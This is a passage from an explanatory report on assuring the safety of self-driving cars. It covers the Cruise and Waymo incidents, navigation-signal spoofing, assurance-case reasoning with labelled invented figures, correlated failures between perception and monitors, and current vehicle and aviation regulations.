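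The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are still examining why a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, so it is too early to assign a fault.

#### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m (20 feet).

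In its recall filing that November, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic. In this case, the perception error triggered a fallback manoeuvre that caused further harm. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision.

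Switching to a trusted fallback works only if the fallback is safe in the vehicle's actual state. Cruise's fallback had no independent check for a person under the car. Staying put would have been safer in that case, but it would be dangerous on a freeway or a railway crossing, so no single manoeuvre is always the right fallback.

### Deliberate interference outside the laboratory

Satellite navigation is the only vehicle sensor that people are known to attack on a large scale. Armed forces jam it or send counterfeit signals (spoofing) to stop drones and missiles, and airliners flying near conflict zones receive the same signals. The airline association IATA reported in 2025 that losses of satellite navigation signals on airliners rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August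 2024, up from about 300 at the start of the year.

Airliners can usually continue without satellite navigation by using inertial sensors and radio beacons, but spoofing has set off false terrain warnings in the cockpit, because the warning system compares the aircraft's false position with a terrain map. Small drones have fewer alternatives. In 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and described Russian electronic warfare as a major threat to them.

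These figures show that attackers will falsify sensor data when they have a strong enough motive. They don't measure the risk to learned perception, since satellite receivers don't use neural networks. Robotaxis also depend less on satellite navigation than drones do, because they mainly locate themselves by comparing LiDAR and camera data with a detailed map. Jamming gives drone designers a reason to use cameras for navigation instead, which would make learned perception a more attractive target.

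People have also interfered with robotaxis on purpose. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car would not move until someone removed the cone. The activists didn't need to understand the software or feed the sensors false data. They exploited the car's cautious response to a real cone, so more accurate perception wouldn't have helped, just as it wouldn't with a misplaced stop sign.

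There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously deceiving the learned perception of a civilian car or drone in regular service, as researchers have done in experiments. That is mildly reassuring, but such an attack could easily pass for an ordinary perception error. The federal crash reports would be an unreliable way to find one, because the companies write the descriptions themselves and leave a lot out. Jang found that the written description didn't mention the police agency in at least 237 of 512 crashes for which the company had named one in the form.

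### Why past miles say little about future attackers

The 3/n bound works because the failure could occur on any mile. An attack can succeed only when someone attempts it. If no one has ever tried to use a laser to hide a pedestrian from a Waymo car, the company's 271.3 million miles would look the same whether the attack always works or never does. For attacks, n would have to be the number of attempts, which nobody knows.

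Attacks can also affect many cars at once, unlike most random failures. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars, each running one of two generations of its driving system. A method that deceives one of these cars would probably work on many others, and attackers could use it repeatedly until Waymo noticed and changed the software.

### What software updates do to the record

The mileage calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's safety figures combine all software releases so far. If the company replaced its software every month, each release would drive about 17 million miles at the pace of early 2026. That is enough to notice a sharp rise in injury crashes, since about 11 would be normal. But even a month without a death would only show that the new release causes fewer than about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

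Miles driven with older software should still count for something, because successive releases share most of their code and training data. Waymo also notes that recent miles dominate its total because the fleet has grown so quickly. More than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026. It is hard to decide how much an old mile should count after a particular change. A new map format may hardly matter, but a retrained detection network could behave differently in situations that the old one handled well.

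Waymo's repairs are a reason not to assume that each release is at least as safe as the last. Its cars still entered closed lanes in October, after the freeway changes in July. Waymo updated its software for school buses in November 2025, but Austin's school district reported at least five more violations after the company had told it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is looking into happened after the update.

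## How an assurance case combines the evidence

Developers use an assurance case to argue that separate pieces of evidence, such as a proof about braking, recorded test drives and a red team's report, support a claim about a vehicle. They start with the claim, such as "this car stops before it reaches a broken-down truck", split it into smaller claims, and connect each one to evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the argument from the documents that support it, since a developer can collect all the required documents without showing what each one contributes.

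Researchers have published assurance cases for small systems, including SMIRK, an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). Templates make these cases easier to write. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a template-based case for a parking system, with separate arguments about the network's data, its design and training, and its tests.

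### A small case for the stopping car

The claim is that on dry roads in daylight, a car travelling at up to 20 m/s stops before it reaches a stationary truck. The car brakes fully, at 5 m/s², when its reported margin falls to 4 m. All probabilities and test results in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if perception overstates the gap by less than 4 m | A machine-checked proof | Full braking gives 5 m/s², and the reported speed is correct |
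| The overstatement stays below 4 m in 99.9% of approaches | 999 recorded approaches, with a largest overstatement of 3.8 m | New approaches resemble the recorded ones |
| If it doesn't, a monitor with its own LiDAR measurement brakes in time in 99% of cases | Tests of the monitor | The causes of perception errors don't also affect the LiDAR |
| The software and data links are intact in all but one in a million approaches | A verified kernel, signed updates and authenticated messages | Nobody has stolen the keys or tampered with the hardware |

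The proof doesn't show how often the error stays below 4 m, so the case also needs the recorded approaches as evidence. These don't rule out an error of 4 m or more in up to one approach in 1,000, so the car has a monitor. The other three claims hold only if the car runs the software the engineers analysed and receives the data its sensors produced.

In a million approaches to a stopped truck, the network would then overstate the gap by 4 m or more 1,000 times. If the monitor fails in 1% of these cases, there would be 10 crashes. Tampered software or data would cause one more, bringing the total to 11. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet one stopped truck a day would have this many crashes in a little under three years.

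The numbers differ in quality. The 0.1% failure rate for perception comes from data, though there is a 5% chance that the engineers recorded unusually easy approaches and the true rate is above 0.3%, which would nearly triple the total. The one in a million for software and data links is a judgement, because no test measures how often somebody steals a key. Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations shouldn't be merged into one confidence score, whereas *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification* computes confidence values for a safety case from the evidence. Such a calculation is useful for finding the weakest claim, but it would be a mistake to present the 11 in a million as a predicted crash rate.

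### When failure probabilities may be multiplied

Adding the 10 and the 1 is safe even if the failures are related, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% to get the 10 is riskier, because the probability that both the network and the monitor fail is the network's failure probability times the probability that the monitor fails *given that the network has failed*. The monitor's overall failure rate can replace that second probability only if the two failures are independent.

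Low sun can break this condition because it dazzles a camera and adds noise to LiDAR measurements. In the following invented example, the car drives towards a low sun in 1% of approaches.

| Conditions | Approaches | Network fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 250 |
| All others | 990,000 | 500 | 5,000 | about 3 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 253 |

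The network still fails in 0.1% of all approaches and the monitor in 1%. But they now fail together on about 253 approaches instead of 10, because their failures occur in the same conditions. Testing each component separately would not reveal this increase.

Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor fails when the network is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 1%, they need about 300 network errors without a monitor failure. Since the network fails once in 1,000 approaches, this takes about 300,000 approaches. They could save time by causing network errors artificially, but those errors may not have the causes that also disable the monitor.

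Low sun is only one possible shared cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that redundant components may share software, calibration, communication links or a power supply.

### How one attack breaks several claims

An attacker can deliberately look for a shared cause of failure. For example, an object that fools both the camera network and the LiDAR makes perception and the monitor fail together. Someone with access to the car's internal network could also change the camera and LiDAR measurements before they reach the computer, which would make the claim about data links false as well.

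A stolen key for signing software updates would be even worse. The attacker could switch off the monitor and replace the perception network, so the 999 recorded approaches would no longer apply. The braking proof would still be correct, but for a controller that the car no longer runs. The same update could reach every car in the fleet.

Nobody knows how often attacks will happen, so the case should not add an estimate of collisions caused by attacks to the 11 per million approaches calculated above. Assuming one attack per 10,000 approaches, with every attack succeeding, would add 100 collisions per million. The case can instead include claims about what a given attacker can do. In the earlier example with three range sensors, if an attacker controls at most one, the error in the gap is at most 2 m. The braking proof then applies, however often the attacker tries. The developer still has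 to show, with attack experiments and ordinary computer security, that the attackers the case covers cannot falsify two sensors at once.

### Where to put trust

#### In checks around the model

Zheng and colleagues proposed the *Foundation Model Assurance Stack* in October 2026 to let foundation models, such as vision-language models, contribute to driving without being trusted. In the stack, a model turns sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, such as "stationary truck, own lane, 45 m ahead", and includes the description's uncertainty. Other software can check this description and reason about it. A Simplex architecture then limits what the learned components may do.

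The same principle applies during development. A foundation model may draft a specification, a monitor or a piece of code, but engineers accept it only after an independent tool, such as a theorem prover, has checked it. An error by the model then delays the work but doesn't weaken the safety argument, as long as the tool checks the right property.

The main attraction is that nobody has to prove a huge network correct. Developers can also replace the network without redoing the whole case. In the stopping car, the braking proof and the kernel proofs would still hold with a new perception network. But the engineers would have to record new approaches and retest the monitor, because the new network may fail in different conditions.

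Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the software can reason correctly from a description that leaves out a pedestrian. An independent LiDAR monitor helps with solid obstacles, but it can't detect that a row of cones closes a lane. Missing a closure like that was the kind of mistake that led to California's freeway ban on Waymo. Avoiding such mistakes still depends on learned perception, regardless of the safeguards around it. The stack is also a research agenda, so nobody has yet measured its failure rate on a vehicle.

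#### In scale and experience

Developers of end-to-end driving, such as Tesla and Wayve, rely more on large training sets, scenario tests and data from their fleets. An end-to-end network can learn to use cues that the designers of a fixed object list didn't think to include, such as a pedestrian's hesitation at the kerb. Some of Waymo's known failures, including the car that slowed down for floodwater but didn't stop, came from bad driving rules rather than bad perception. Learning from many human drivers might avoid some of these failures. Fleet data also measures crashes directly, while the small assurance case above covers only one kind of obstacle on dry roads in daylight.

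However, a good record is little evidence of safety against attacks nobody has tried, and it loses some of its value with each software update. Scenario tests cover only situations that someone imagined or a fleet encountered. If the network never outputs a distance to the truck, the braking proof does not apply.

An independent monitor can still supervise a car that has no bound on its perception error, because the monitor needs only its own measurement and the proposed command. But the monitor then has to be good enough to make up for the missing bound. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* notes that earlier safety cases are hard to reuse for models that drive from images and written instructions, and proposes safety case templates for these models.

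#### In proofs, as far as the model of the world is right

Critics of formal proofs argue that a proof about a physical system is only as good as its model of the world. In the stopping-car example, gravity on a 5% downhill slope reduces the car's deceleration from 5 to about 4.5 m/s², so it needs about 44.3 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m. The extra distance exceeds the 4 m allowance, so the car hits the truck even if perception is perfect, although the theorem is still true.

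Proofs about separate components can also rest on incompatible assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that the combined system may then be unsafe, even if each component has passed verification. For instance, the perception team might measure the distance to the centre of a 10 m long truck ahead, while the braking proof assumes the distance is to the truck's rear. Both teams' results would be correct, but the car would have 5 m less room to brake than the proof assumes.

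The results of test drives also depend on the slope, and a proof at least requires engineers to write the assumption down. They can then repeat the proof with 4.5 m/s², or have the car measure the slope and brake earlier. Proofs about software are also more reliable than proofs about traffic, because a processor is much easier to model than a road. The critics are right that proofs are limited, but this is a reason to test the assumptions rather than to stop using proofs.

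### What the rules demand in December 2026

Industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform inadequately, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns the overall safety case to UL 4600. The table shows how each standard could contribute to the case for the stopping car.

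| Standard | Possible contribution |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Evidence that a failed part or a software bug doesn't disable the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Tests of perception with low sun, overturned trucks and other difficult scenes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument about the safety of the neural network, including its training data |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An analysis of threats to sensors, data links and updates |
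| UL 4600 | A check that the overall argument covers all the relevant topics |

These standards leave developers a lot of freedom. For highly automated cars, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for its components, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds it vague on how to do this. The low sun in the earlier example caused trouble in this calculation. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites the view that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together don't adequately address AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is meant to help fill this gap.

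#### Binding rules for cars

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an international vehicle rule overseen by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is already in force. To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management, valid for at most three years. It must also assess the vehicle's risks exhaustively, protect against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures itself. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

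The UN regulation on automated driving isn't in force yet. The responsible UN forum approved it in June 2026 in two versions, for two groups of countries. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's approvals, six months to object. The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

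The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides how to bring that version into national law. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

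Both UN versions require a safety case. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor the cars after they go on sale. The Korea Herald reports that manufacturers must provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk". But according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

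This flexibility makes sense for a technology whose failures nobody can list in advance. But approval then depends heavily on how well the assessor spots weak arguments, such as multiplying two probabilities without evidence that the events are independent. The motoring federation FIA considers the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed several additions in October 2026, including an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

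#### Aircraft and drones

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people. A central idea is learning assurance, which means evidence that the training data represents the intended operating conditions and that the trained model works on new data from those conditions. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Its guidance appears stricter than the UN rules for cars about how developers build a network, but so far it is not aimed at fully autonomous systems.

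ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes runtime assurance similar to Simplex. It also distinguishes data of assured quality from other data, which matters for any monitor that shares a camera with the network.

### What falls between safety and security

Safety and security engineers usually follow different standards and write separate cases. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) treats security cases as a separate practice. A newer standard for highly automated cars, described in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, gives guidance on demonstrating safety but only outlines cybersecurity. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that separate assessments can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and actuators. They point out that false laser returns are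 a security incident because someone causes them deliberately, and also a safety incident because they can cause a collision.

Safety and security analyses could both easily miss a pattern on the back of a truck that hides the truck from a car's perception network. ISO 21448 covers perception errors but leaves attacks to the security standards. UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the pattern doesn't touch any component of the car. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and interference or physical tampering with sensors, but not altered road scenes or attacks on neural networks. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include the pattern, but they would have to identify it themselves.

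Some of the prescribed protections also don't suit attacks on perception. To guard against false messages, including those from satellites, the regulation requires the vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered. A car can check the digital signature on a message, but a traffic sign has no signature. Comparing data from different sources would be more useful, but the regulation mentions it only as a possible measure against another threat.

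The two disciplines also measure risk differently. Safety engineers estimate how often a failure occurs, while security engineers usually rate how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do. For the stopping car, the safety team would supply the 99.9% figure from approaches without an attacker, and the security team would supply evidence that the software and data links are intact. Unless someone assigns the task, neither team has to show that the error stays below 4 m when an attacker changes the scene.

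A software update that improves security can invalidate the evidence for the perception network's ordinary error rate. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities within a reasonable time, which favours quick updates. But if an update retrains the network to resist a new attack, the 999 recorded approaches no longer support the 99.9% figure. The manufacturer then has to choose between leaving a known weakness in place while it collects new data and releasing a network whose ordinary error rate it hasn't yet measured.
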